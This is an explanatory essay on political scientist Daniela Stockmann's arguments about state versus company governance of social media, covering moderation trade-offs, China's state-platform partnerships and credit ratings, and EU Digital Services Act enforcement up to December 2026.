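# Daniela Stockmann on Tech Companies, the Public Interest and the State's Role in Governing Platforms

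## Stockmann's question and her case against company self-regulation

Daniela Stockmann is a political scientist who studies how governments, companies and citizens govern social media in China and Europe. She is Professor of Digital Governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, where she directs the Centre for Digital Governance. Her re:publica conference profile, *Danie Stockmann*, lists a doctorate from the University of Michigan, a 2013 book on Chinese media that won the Goldsmith Book Prize, and advisory work for policymakers in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States.

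In 2022 Stockmann published "Tech companies and the public interest: the role of the state in governing social ..." in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. The article is part of a special issue she edited with Lance Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Washington. She asks who should make sure that a few private companies run their services in the public interest, and how much of that job falls to the state. In the same journal, Bennett argued that scholars had written a great deal about how to organise regulation but had been much less clear about the values it should serve.

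In this debate, a platform is an online service such as Facebook or WeChat that hosts and ranks what its users post. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) uses the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's definition, which adds that the company did not produce most of the content and that it processes data about its users for advertising and profit. Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, block, filter or show to fewer people. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules without binding public oversight. Under co-regulation, the law sets duties, companies work out how to meet them, and public bodies check the result.

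By the time Stockmann wrote, Europe had tried several combinations of state regulation and company self-regulation. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 largely exempted platforms from liability for individual posts if they had a system for removing material when notified. Companies wrote their own rules as well. In *The platform governance triangle*, Gorwa (2019) listed thirteen later schemes for governing online content and sorted them by who ran them. Only two were laws that states had made alone. One of these, Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, made networks with more than two million German users liable if they failed to remove illegal content quickly. Most of the rest were voluntary, including an EU code on disinformation and the appeals body that Facebook was then setting up for itself. Gorwa already saw the field moving from self-regulation towards more government intervention.

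### The argument, premise by premise

Stockmann's case rests on four premises. They come from what she and her centre wrote after the 2022 article, mainly in a June 2023 blog post.

The post, Stockmann (2023), *How will the European Union govern social media platforms*, starts from the fact that somebody has to moderate platforms. Companies did so from the beginning because they had to separate spam from the posts their users valued. A service without moderation is not a serious option, so the argument is about who should moderate and under what supervision.

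Her second premise is that nobody can moderate content without error. Companies have discovered this, and any company, state or combination of the two that takes over the job will also face criticism.

Stockmann also points to what she calls the knowledge gap, the difference between what companies know about their platforms and what policymakers and society know. A user whose post disappears can't tell whether she broke a rule or an automated system misread her post. A minister who reads about her case can't tell how many others there are like it, while the company can at least investigate.

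The last premise is that companies, left alone, do not take enough responsibility for how their power affects society. In the post, Stockmann mentions the concern about their "lack of responsibility" but does not explain where it comes from. The research page of her centre at the Hertie School gives part of an explanation, which is that targeted advertising contributes significantly to the problems of social media.

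In her post, Stockmann explains "public interest" in procedural terms, as transparency, public responsibility and accountability, rather than as a list of posts that should stay up or come down. The advantage of this definition is that people who disagree bitterly about speech may still agree that a company should explain how it makes decisions. But a company could document its procedures carefully, answer every question about them, and still run a service that makes public life worse. Bennett's complaint about missing principles applies here, because even when the public can see what a company is doing, it still needs some standard by which to judge it.

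Stockmann concludes from these premises that the state should regulate platforms' internal procedures rather than individual posts. She calls this the process-based approach, and her main example is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online services. Under this approach, the state requires companies to be more transparent but does not moderate content itself. It also needs well-resourced agencies that work with researchers and other outsiders to use the information companies disclose.

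Stockmann's three premises are not equally strong. Moderators do make mistakes, but this is no argument against companies in particular, since a ministry would make them too. Her other two claims together count against self-regulation, because companies decide in private which mistakes to make and have their own reasons for those decisions.

### Why no filter gets it right

Stockmann says automatic tools do 90 percent of moderation, a general figure that she does not break down by platform or type of post. The figure does not measure how well the tools moderate. She also says that filters are either too restrictive, removing harmless posts (false positives), or too lax, letting harmful ones through (false negatives).

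An invented example shows the trade-off between the two errors. Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts and 1 percent of them, 10,000, are harmful. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful posts and wrongly removes 2 percent of the harmless ones. It misses 500 harmful posts (5 percent of 10,000) and deletes 19,800 harmless ones (2 percent of 990,000). Even with these low error rates, about two thirds of the posts it deletes are harmless, because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones.

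The company can now change the setting. The rates for the other two rows are invented as well.

| Setting | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly removed | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer | 80% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 4,950 |
| Original | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 |
| Stricter | 99% | 5% | 100 | 49,500 |

Moving from the laxer setting to the original one catches 1,500 more harmful posts and deletes 14,850 more harmless ones, or about ten harmless posts for each harmful one. Moving from the original setting to the stricter one catches only 400 more harmful posts and deletes another 29,700 harmless ones, about 74 for each. Whether that is worth it depends on the posts. Deleting 74 holiday pictures may be justified if it stops a credible death threat, but not if it stops only an insult. Engineers cannot settle this from the data, because someone has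 to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. Under self-regulation, a person who works for the company makes that judgment.

Filters are improving, and a better one would reduce both errors at once, but the example assumes that everyone agrees on which 10,000 posts are harmful. In the workshops that Blackwell held with moderation professionals, one academic said that in one of the biggest datasets about a third of the human raters disagree even over posts labelled "toxic". Joseph Seering, then a researcher at Stanford, concluded that beyond a certain level there is no objective truth for a model to match. A data science manager at Twitter said that the hardest cases go to human reviewers because the algorithms can't settle them, and the reviewers then have to rely on their own reading of the guidelines. The workshops took place in the summer of 2022, and the technology has advanced a lot since,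 but people still disagree about what counts as harassment.

### What practitioners report about the companies

Stockmann's fourth premise needs evidence from inside the companies, which Blackwell's study helps provide. She ran six online workshops with 33 practitioners who had a combined 230 years of moderation experience. They came from companies such as Meta, Google, Twitter and Discord, and from universities and non-profit organisations. Participants first listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale and mapped how moderation currently works. They then redrew the map as if money and technology were unlimited, and discussed which steps were feasible within one, five and ten years.

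Many of them described a conflict between growth and safety. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that everyone at Facebook was optimising for engagement, meaning how much users read, click and comment, and that anything that reduced harm also reduced engagement. She also said performance reviews rewarded new features over the slow work of dealing with the firms that employ outsourced moderators. A data scientist at Google said that doing nothing is always easier to justify, because people see wrong moderation decisions at once, whereas the damage from moderating too little builds up slowly and is hard to measure.

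Some of their comments suggest that companies' reluctance to spend money doesn't fully explain the problem. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder doubted that even unlimited resources would produce perfect moderation, because money doesn't settle conflicts of values. Matthew Katsaros of Yale, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, said that Facebook had spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people, but he could not say that things had improved. These comments fit Stockmann's second premise better than her fourth.

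The study's evidence is limited because Blackwell recruited industry participants largely among people she already knew, and most of the group were Western and highly educated. She has also worked in the field herself, at Meta and Twitter among others. The workshops recorded what practitioners believe about their employers and did not measure harm on the platforms. However, eleven of the seventeen anonymous participants were full-time employees of major technology companies at the time and had little to gain by criticising their employers, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible.

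Events since the workshops bear more directly on self-regulation. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he cut half the workforce, including nearly a third of the safety team, and restored more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell cites research finding that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the following weeks. In January 2025 Meta, citing free expression, ended its third-party fact-checking and sharply reduced automated detection and demotion of posts.

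Meta's decision looks like a move to the laxer row of the table. Someone who worries about wrongful deletion could reasonably welcome it. But neither the people who wanted the old rules nor those who wanted the new ones had a binding say, and Meta could reverse itself again at any time. Methodical critics of self-regulation seem to find this a stronger objection than any single bad decision, and it applies even to companies whose current rules are good.

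### Three policy options, and the money behind the third

Stockmann's centre compares three ways of responding. The first is content moderation and information control, meaning the deletion, filtering and blocking of harmful or illegal posts. The centre studies this mainly in China, where Stockmann and her co-author Ting Luo describe a partnership between the state and large technology firms. The second is the DSA's process-based approach. The third combines competition rules with alternative business models. Stockmann's colleague Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova, an economist at the European Commission, work on detecting market dominance, while Stockmann studies alternatives to the dominant business model.

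That model is targeted advertising. The company offers its service for free, records what each person reads, watches and clicks, and charges advertisers for reaching the people most likely to respond. The longer people stay on the platform, the more data the company collects and the more adverts it can show, so it has a reason to rank posts by how well they hold attention. Posts that alarm or enrage people often hold it very well. Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello (2026), in *Governing Social Media as a Public Utility*, compare the result to pollution, because the company keeps the profit from engagement while society suffers the harm from the misinformation that helped to produce it. Blackwell, however, lists advertisers among those who press platforms to prevent harm.

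Competition lawyers start from the size of the companies. Guggenberger (2023), in *Moderating Monopolies*, calls the dysfunction of online public debate a market power problem "at its core", because Apple, Google and Meta control the most important bottlenecks. His remedies include antitrust law and interoperability, which would let people communicate across services. People who leave Facebook currently lose their contacts there. If they could keep them, a company that moderated badly would risk losing users. Open Society Foundations' *Regulating the Digital Public Sphere* (2021) listed interoperability alongside breaking up dominant companies, banning excessive data collection through third-party trackers, and regulating platforms as public utilities.

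Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello doubt that smaller companies would behave better, because a small platform funded by advertising still needs users' attention. They want to change who runs the service and what it is for. Their public utility model would set up public platforms alongside private ones, much as the BBC exists alongside commercial television. It would work roughly as follows.

- Public platforms would remove only illegal material, with courts enforcing the limits. Misleading but lawful posts would stay available and rank lower.
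- Ranking would follow social connections, users' interests and their up- and downvotes, aggregated across the whole population so that no single camp's favourites dominate. Digital identifiers would make it harder to rig the vote without exposing who the voters are.
- Independent boards would set ranking policy and funding. The model is German public broadcasting, where groups such as unions and religious organisations choose board members and politicians may not control editorial decisions.
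- Private platforms would answer to a regulator similar to Britain's Ofcom, which would examine how their algorithms distribute attention, how they turn it into money and what effects follow. Persistent offenders could face antitrust action, expropriation or closure.

The proposal is more concrete than most, but it has weaknesses. Its funding would come from fees, donations, premium services, possibly taxes, and also advertising, which would restore some of the incentive the design is meant to remove. Votes measure popularity, and a false story can be popular with nearly everyone. Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello concede that aggregation may marginalise people with unusual views, that separate national platforms could fragment the network, and that a public platform is only as independent as the institutions around it. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, a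 literature review, places public-utility rules at the comprehensive end of state regulation and identifies the risk that any such involvement could end with governments controlling the means of communication. The platform would also have to attract users. A German policy paper from the Open Social Web Alliance, published in December 2026 as Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Zukunftsfähige soziale Netzwerke gemeinwohlorientiert skalieren*, treats this as a separate problem alongside infrastructure, governance, funding and public mandate.

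Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello disagree with Stockmann about the DSA. They count it among the laws that leave moderation to corporations and so leave the conflict of interest intact, while she sees it as a way to constrain those corporations. Her remedy addresses the main cause if the trouble is mostly that outsiders can't see what companies do, but inspection alone won't be enough if companies would do the same things in full view because they are profitable. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, takes a position between the two. He wants regulation to change companies' incentives until they become trustworthy institutions, and he wants many different kinds of company to survive it. Stockmann's centre is interested in business models, which suggests that she does not think procedure is the whole answer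 either.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

None of the works in this debate is a direct reply to Stockmann's article, but several contain arguments she would have to meet.

One objection to Stockmann's case is that governments have trouble regulating multinational firms. Gorwa points out that industry lobbies against the rules, companies sit in other jurisdictions, and regulators often act before anyone has properly documented the harm. Voluntary codes can start sooner and reach further. Blackwell's participants mostly wanted more regulation, but they also doubted that lawmakers understood the subject well enough and expected companies to look for loopholes. These are good reasons to distrust detailed rules about content, but they are weaker against Stockmann because her approach aims to reduce regulators' ignorance.

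Companies can also point to their own checks. Meta established its Oversight Board in 2020 to review content decisions and hear users' appeals, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had compared such a body to a supreme court. Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello dismiss the board as closer to a publicity stunt because it depends on Meta for its structure and money. *Regulating Digital Platforms in Times of Democratic Crisis*, a paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, offers the more measured view that such internal mechanisms have added some safeguards to companies' decisions but left their concentration of power unchanged. That view seems fairer, because an appeal that restores a wrongly deleted post helps the person who wrote it, even if it doesn't change the setting that deleted the post.

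A more ambitious defence would reform the company from within. *What is the Point of Social Media?* argues that platforms already perform public functions when they decide which issues and ideas become visible, and should therefore adopt a socially beneficial corporate purpose. Stockmann could accept this aim but would question how to enforce it, because without access to a platform's workings, outsiders could not tell whether a company had changed its purpose or only its mission statement. Flew (2022), in *Why Tech Regulators Need to Think Like Google*, goes further and urges regulators to challenge the idea that technology companies look after the public good better than government agencies.

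Stockmann's approach also faces criticism from the opposite side. *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance* examines two popular remedies: giving civil society more influence through transparency and consultation, and holding platforms to the legal principles that bind public institutions. It finds that both are limited in making platforms democratically accountable, partly because both treat social media companies as unlike all other companies. Stockmann's approach is close to the first remedy because it relies on transparency and outside participants, though she backs it with binding law and fines.

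*Lecture II: Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) raises the most difficult objection, which concerns the state. It argues that private platforms can be a bulwark against authoritarian governments, because citizens need somewhere to organise that the government does not run, and that platforms lose this capacity if the state routinely directs them. The lecture is still critical of private platforms as governors of public debate. It cites their record on copyright, where they protected themselves from liability and favoured rights holders over everyone else.

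Stockmann would presumably answer that the state in her proposal supervises procedures and never rules on individual posts. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because an agency that can fine a company over its procedures can also informally tell the company which posts it would prefer not to see. Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello, who want a larger role for the state than she does, count state capture among the main dangers to any platform, public or private, citing VKontakte in Russia and WeChat in China.

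## China: the state and large platforms as partners

In *Governing Digital China* (2025), Stockmann and Ting Luo, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, argue that large companies and ordinary users influence the Chinese state more than outsiders assume. They spent more than ten years testing the usual view that the government gives orders and companies like Tencent carry them out. Tencent is private, but Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello count its platform WeChat as captured by the state.

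### The digital dilemma

*The Digital Dilemma*, the book's opening chapter (Stockmann and Luo, 2025), starts from a problem that many governments have with the internet. The technology that helps an economy grow also makes it easier for people to organise against those in power. A government loses some of that growth if it blocks too much and puts its own position at risk if it blocks too little. In the podcast interview *Transcript*, Stockmann told Kuo (2026) that Phil Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute and his co-authors coined the term "digital dilemma", and that German and European policymakers now feel threatened too.

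China has sought both to expand internet use and to control it. The share of its population online rose from 1.8 percent in 2000 to 75.6 percent in 2022. The state also built a firewall that blocks Facebook, Google and Wikipedia. By 2023, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had ranked China the worst abuser of internet freedom nine years running.

Complete control would also leave the government ignorant of how much support it has, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. The government can learn some of this from what people read, post and buy online, but only if they use the services willingly. Stockmann and Luo conclude that the state needs "partial liberalization", for political reasons as well as economic ones.

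### How companies and users gain influence

In *Popular Corporatism*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) contrast two systems of governing platforms. Under command and control, the state decides and the platforms implement, while under popular corporatism, large firms and citizens also influence the state from below. Stockmann and Luo describe each system in its extreme form to make the contrast clear, but China mixes the two, and the mixture varies by region and platform.

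Tencent, Sina, Alibaba and Baidu get their influence partly from their engineers, infrastructure, users and user data. Chinese officials can order a company to delete a post, but they don't know how to build an app that hundreds of millions of people want to use.

A company becomes a consultant when officials ask for its advice. In an interview published as *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), Stockmann gave the example of a government that wants to publicise the Communist Party's achievements in Fujian province. It asks Tencent, or Sina, which runs the Twitter-like service Weibo, how to do this online, and the staff who advise it help shape the campaign. A company becomes an insider when it is paid to do some of the governing itself, for example by running the publicity or building digital infrastructure. Although Sina is one of the smaller firms,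 it became an insider because its audience mattered for political stability.

In return, the companies get market access, subsidies and favourable policies on top of the fees. They also gain some room to refuse government demands, because punishing a company harms a government that depends on its data and expertise. In *Governing Digital China*, a report on a talk that Stockmann and Luo gave in November 2025, Nguyen writes that platforms with more insider access tend to face less censorship.

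Users matter because the companies make money from their activity. Stockmann and Luo use the term "bottom line" for the point at which people post less or move to another platform. Most Chinese users want more privacy and less censorship, and some post less or switch when a platform requires their real names. The company sees in its data that activity has dropped, which gives it a commercial reason to resist government demands that would drive many more people away.

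This influence is weak, because only large groups of users that the company wants to keep can change what it does. Stockmann told Hendrix that 99 percent of Chinese internet users are on WeChat, and people find it hard to leave a service that all their friends use. A company can also notice that users are unhappy and do nothing, as she says American platforms sometimes do.

The state can still overrule everyone else. Stockmann and Luo compare the central government to the chief executive of a large corporation, who sets the strategy and signals how much freedom others have in carrying it out. The government can also resort to direct control, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

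In China, platform companies gained influence and became more important to the government while their users were losing room to speak. Stockmann and Luo (2025), in *The Role of Companies in Social Media Governance*, describe the years under Hu Jintao, who led China until 2012–13, as loose command and control with many choices for users. Popular corporatism emerged at the end of that period and took off under Xi Jinping, as the state tightened its control of the internet.

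### Credit ratings: a policy that began in a company

The term "social credit system" in China covers commercial credit ratings, local governments' programmes to influence behaviour, and court blacklists. Foreign reports often describe the system as one score for each citizen, which Kuo calls a myth. Stockmann and Luo concentrate on the commercial ratings, mainly Alibaba's Sesame Credit and Tencent's equivalent, because these are what most Chinese people know and use.

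Luo explained to Hendrix that lenders had no credit history to go on, because many people paid in cash and had no bank account or rarely used one, and the financial system was fragmented. Alibaba and Tencent could assess people from their payments. Alibaba had developed a financial credit rating by 2008, six years before the central government announced plans for a social credit system. When the People's Bank of China took charge of the financial part of that system, it relied heavily on both companies. The state also wanted them to share their data centrally. They resisted, and the state treated them more leniently than other companies.

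Some scholars say the commercial ratings don't belong to the social credit system. If they are right, Alibaba's resistance is weaker evidence of its power over government policy. Stockmann and Luo reply that the ratings connect the system's economic side with its social and political side. The boundary is hard to draw. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* found thousands of documents regulating the system but no clear definition of "credit".

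### Interviews, contracts and surveys

Stockmann and Luo interviewed 20 experts in 2015, including product managers at Tencent, Sina and Baidu, and held background conversations with three current and former Alibaba employees in 2022. They also interviewed 92 users in 2015 and 2016 and based their survey questions on those conversations.

Their other evidence about the companies comes from procurement notices, in which government bodies announce what they want to buy. Some name Tencent, Sina, Alibaba or Baidu as the only qualified supplier, which Stockmann and Luo read as a sign that the state depends on them. That is plausible, though an official might also write this to avoid a competitive tender. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed some 3,100 notices from 2007 to 2020 and emphasised that the authorities were buying software and services to track, manipulate or erase online speech. The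 two readings are compatible, since a state can depend on a company for the means to control its citizens.

The evidence about users comes mainly from face-to-face surveys.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Survey | April–June 2008 | 3,989 | 72% |
| Beijing China Internet Survey | December 2017–April 2018 | 2,522 | 50% |
| China Internet Survey | July–September 2018 | 3,144 | 67.1% |

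The researchers picked random geographical locations instead of drawing names from official lists, so the samples include migrant workers, whom list-based surveys usually miss. This method also has an advantage over online panels, since only 3 percent of Chinese internet users say they have answered online surveys for payment. However, the 2018 national survey left out Tibet and Xinjiang, where political control is especially severe.

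Stockmann and Luo (2025), in *Citizens and Social Media Platforms*, distinguish users who discuss politics from "lurkers", who only read, though both leave data behind. Privacy concerns mattered less than people's other motives for taking part, and only about 12 percent of internet users got around the firewall to look for political information. Platform design also matters. In *Which Social Media Facilitate Online Public Opinion in China?*, Stockmann and Luo (2017) used interviews to explain why political debate emerges more easily on some services than on others. In a 2019 follow-up with Mingming Shen, they added a national survey and an online experiment, and found that Weibo, where posts are public, encourages political talk, while WeChat, which is built around private connections, tends to inhibit it.

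*Implications for Political Trust* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) reports the main result on trust, which is that users who find discussion on WeChat less controlled and more diverse also tend to trust the central government more. Similarly, people in communities where the credit ratings feel like a financial service are more likely to think nobody will use their data for political purposes, and they support the state's involvement more. According to Kuo's summary, residents trust the state most where Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, is most embedded in daily life.

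### What people tell an interviewer

People in an authoritarian country may not tell a stranger that they distrust the government. To reduce this problem, Stockmann and Luo repeatedly tested the wording of their questions to make them less sensitive. They also cite earlier research on similar Chinese surveys, which found that worried people tend to skip a question rather than lie, and few people skipped questions in their own surveys. They add that respondents reported actively discussing politics, which frightened people would presumably have played down.

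These replies are weaker for questions about political trust, where Stockmann and Luo acknowledge that other researchers have found biased answers. Those researchers used list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without the sensitive statement shows how many people hold that view without exposing anyone. Stockmann and Luo left this method out in 2018 because people in the pretests found it extremely confusing.

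Bias can also create a link between two answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are cautious and always say both that online discussion is open and that they trust the government. Of the other 800, half find discussion open and half don't, and 60 percent of each half trust the government. In total, 600 people call discussion open, and 440 of them, or 73 percent, express trust. Among the 400 who don't call it open, 60 percent do. The cautious users account for the entire 13-point gap. Repeating the comparison for another platform would not remove the gap, because these users would answer the same way.

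In a 2025 article on online political discussion, Stockmann and Luo report that people who worry about political repercussions or about giving socially acceptable answers see more diversity in online discussion. People who follow political arguments closely may simply notice both the range of opinion and the danger, but the finding still makes it harder to conclude that openness causes trust.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say they trust the central government. *Decoding Political Trust in China* starts from a national survey in which 85 per cent said they did, and argues that this figure overstates their trust. It interprets the answer as faith in the leadership's good intentions, and trust in local government as a sign of whether people think the leadership can make officials behave. An older survey, *Few in China Complain About Internet Controls* (Fallows 2008), found that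 over 80 per cent of Chinese respondents wanted someone to manage or control the internet, and most thought it should be the government. This doesn't contradict Stockmann and Luo, since a person could want protection from fraud and still dislike political censorship, but it suggests that "less censorship" is too simple a description of what users want.

### Bradford's three models and other readings

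In *Digital Empires* (2023), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford divides the world's approaches to technology into three models. The American model is market-driven and leaves most decisions to companies. The Chinese model is state-driven, and the government uses technology for economic growth and political control. The European model is rights-driven, and governments make rules to protect citizens.

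Stockmann and Luo use Bradford's division but disagree with the usual understanding of the Chinese part. They accept that China's model is "state-driven" in the sense that the central government sets the goals. The term is less accurate about who works out the policies, since Alibaba was rating people's credit before the government had a plan. Bradford endorsed the book as a challenge to "the conventional account of China's top-down policies". The American and Chinese models have also moved closer together in one respect. Stockmann, Felix Garten and Luo compared user agreements from 2014 to 2019 and found that American platforms increasingly applied different content rules in different regions, as Chinese platforms already did.

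Other scholars give the state more weight. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) presents social credit as a way for the state to comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control its subjects. In *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, Lin and Milhaupt (2023) study how the state rates businesses and see a possible shift to "surveillance state capitalism". *Governing Digital China* leaves out these ratings, a significant gap in a book about companies' bargaining power, because ratings give the government another way to discipline companies. The thesis *Trust is good, control is better* also rejects the idea of a single centralised system, but it attributes the variety to relations between central and local government and competition among bureaucracies, so regional differences alone can't prove that companies have power.

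### Whether it will last, and whether others can copy it

Much of the evidence predates the pandemic and Beijing's antitrust campaign against technology companies. Stockmann told Hendrix that researchers can no longer run a survey like the one in the trust study in China, because the remaining surveys are mostly online and can't include political questions. Researchers therefore can't repeat the study to see whether the pattern survived.

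Stockmann is reluctant to make predictions. Before 2008 she expected a major crisis to test the system severely, but it remained stable after the Sichuan earthquake that year. She can imagine the leadership opening up again to revive growth, or becoming so insecure that it returns to command and control and rules an unhappy population. In January 2026 Luo worried about Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. She thinks the government may control the remaining companies more tightly if others can leave after benefiting from state support.

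Other authoritarian governments have copied the visible parts of China's model. Iran announced plans for a separate national internet in 2012, and Russia took steps towards its own firewall in 2019. The partnership between the state and large platforms is harder to copy because the state must have enough money to become a valuable client and believe in steering the economy. Stockmann and Luo found that some governments in Vietnam and Singapore paid companies for services in a similar way, but found little evidence that any country had adopted the whole model.

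### A strong state and the public interest

The Chinese state has much of what critics of self-regulation ask for. It can compel the largest companies to act and works closely with them, and their user agreements are surprisingly open about what people may publish. But Stockmann, Garten and Luo note that this openness has implications for self-censorship, since users who know the limits can silence themselves before anyone deletes a post. Stockmann's definition of the public interest includes accountability as well as transparency, but these companies answer to the Communist Party, and users who can leave a platform to show displeasure can't vote the government out.

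If Stockmann and Luo are right, a more open platform can make an authoritarian government more popular, and a useful payment service can make people less worried about surveillance. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether the state is acting in the public interest.

Stockmann thinks Europe can learn the value of a clear goal from China. She told Hendrix that she sees the advantages of the EU's many digital laws but not what kind of democracy they are meant to produce. The most promising idea she has found is a network of smaller, connected platforms, such as the Eurosky project, which aims to link Bluesky and Mastodon. She is hesitant even about this idea, because building something separate from the United States could fragment the internet further.

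## The European Union: regulating how platforms assess and manage risk

Under the DSA, companies still decide which posts to remove, while the EU supervises how they run their services and address the harm those services may cause. In her 2023 post, Stockmann argues that this process-based approach serves the public interest because it narrows the knowledge gap and holds companies accountable for their own plans.

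Before the DSA, a minister who worried that Instagram was harming teenagers could do little more than ask Meta about it. Now, under a form of co-regulation, Meta must answer in writing every year, an outside auditor examines the answer, and a careless answer can lead to a fine.

Stockmann contrasts the approach with content moderation a little too sharply. The DSA also requires platforms to let users report illegal posts and complain about moderation decisions. In November 2026 the European Commission announced that Meta had promised to make both easier (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). These are still rules about procedure, but they deal with individual posts much more directly than an annual report does.

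### From the user threshold to the fine

The DSA places its strictest duties on very large online platforms, which Article 33 defines as those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is 10 percent of the EU's population, according to the law professor Steve Peers (2026). Stockmann gives the right number but calls it 10 percent of users. These platforms include shops and travel sites, such as Zalando and Booking.com, as well as social media. TikTok qualifies with about 170 million EU users, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*.

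A platform above the threshold must set up an internal compliance department, which Stockmann says is in charge of risk assessment. The department's staff work for the company, and Blackwell's participants described employers that rewarded growth over safety, so a compliance officer may have to give unwelcome news to people with more power.

The company then assesses its own risks. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* sets out the areas that Article 34 requires it to cover:

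- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

For TikTok, one such risk comes from the "For You" feed, an endless stream of videos that an algorithm picks for each user. The European Commission explains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. A 14-year-old who lingers over videos about sadness or body image will see more of them. A serious assessment would estimate how many minors end up in such a "rabbit hole", how badly it affects them, and which features of the app lead them there.

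Article 35 requires the company to take "appropriate, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The law doesn't prescribe particular measures, so the company has a lot of freedom in choosing them. TikTok might, for example, mix in other subjects after several sad videos, or turn off autoplay for younger users. An outside auditor examines the assessment and the measures once a year.

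Each member state also appoints a Digital Services Coordinator. Together the coordinators form the European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission and can publish guidelines on interpreting the risk duties. Stockmann's point about well-resourced agencies applies to much of the DSA, but only the Commission can enforce the risk duties against the largest platforms, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Commission takes the lead*. For these duties, a coordinator mostly provides information. If parents in Prague complain about TikTok, the Czech coordinator can pass their complaints to the Commission but can't decide the case.

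*Favouring Platforms over Citizens?* (Falkner, 2026) describes the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand access to a platform's databases and algorithms and an explanation of how they work. It can also order the company to keep documents or undergo extra audits. If it suspects a breach, it first publishes preliminary findings, and the company may read the file and reply. The TikTok case had reached this stage by November 2026, when the Commission's preliminary view was that the company had neither properly assessed the rabbit-hole risk nor done enough about it.

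If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, mentions reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. The company must also submit a plan to fix the violations, and the Commission can impose periodic penalties if it doesn't comply.

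The Commission has little to threaten a company with beyond fines. Falkner notes that even as a last resort, when a breach persists and causes serious harm, the Commission can only ask the national coordinator to ask a court to restrict access to the service temporarily.

### What the auditors check

Stockmann expected consulting companies to carry out the audits, and she wrote that they would check only whether a platform had put its announced procedures into place. If they checked nothing else, the audits would be of little use, because a company could write an undemanding plan, follow it and pass every year.

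According to *The Politics of Risk*, audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act cover both the risk assessment and the measures against the risks. Article 35 requires those measures to be effective, so a conscientious auditor has to ask whether they work.

In July 2026 the Commission found that children aged 13 to 15 could easily switch their TikTok accounts from private to public, and that anyone on the internet could see the private accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offered private accounts to minors would have missed both problems. According to McNeil, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that default settings for minors were "not a beauty contest" and had to be effective.

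Stockmann may still be right about what auditors do in practice. A consultant can visit a safety team to confirm that it exists, but has no comparable way to check whether the team has made teenagers less unhappy. Auditors also depend on the company for most of their information. Her description is too narrow as a summary of the law, but it is a reasonable warning that an audit can end up covering only the questions that are easy to answer.

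Stockmann wrote more broadly that the DSA would help public authorities hold platforms to their own risk assessments and internal procedures. This claim needs the same correction, because the Commission has since gone further and punished companies for the poor quality of the assessments themselves.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission opened investigations under the DSA but fined nobody until December 2025. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, which appeared before that first fine, attributes the delay partly to the complexity of the law and partly to politics, especially tensions with the United States during trade negotiations.

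| Date | Company | Subject | Stage | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading blue checkmarks, among other breaches | Decision | €120 million |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary | |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | Decision | €200 million |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary | |
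| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Poor assessment and mitigation of the risk from illegal products | Decision | €550 million |
| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Visibility of minors' accounts | Preliminary | |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the feed | Preliminary | |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary | |

The three fines total €870 million, including €750 million for breaches of the risk duties. The Temu case shows most clearly how the European Commission judges a risk assessment. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objected that the online shop had relied on general information about its industry instead of evidence about its own service. Temu had also failed to properly examine how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

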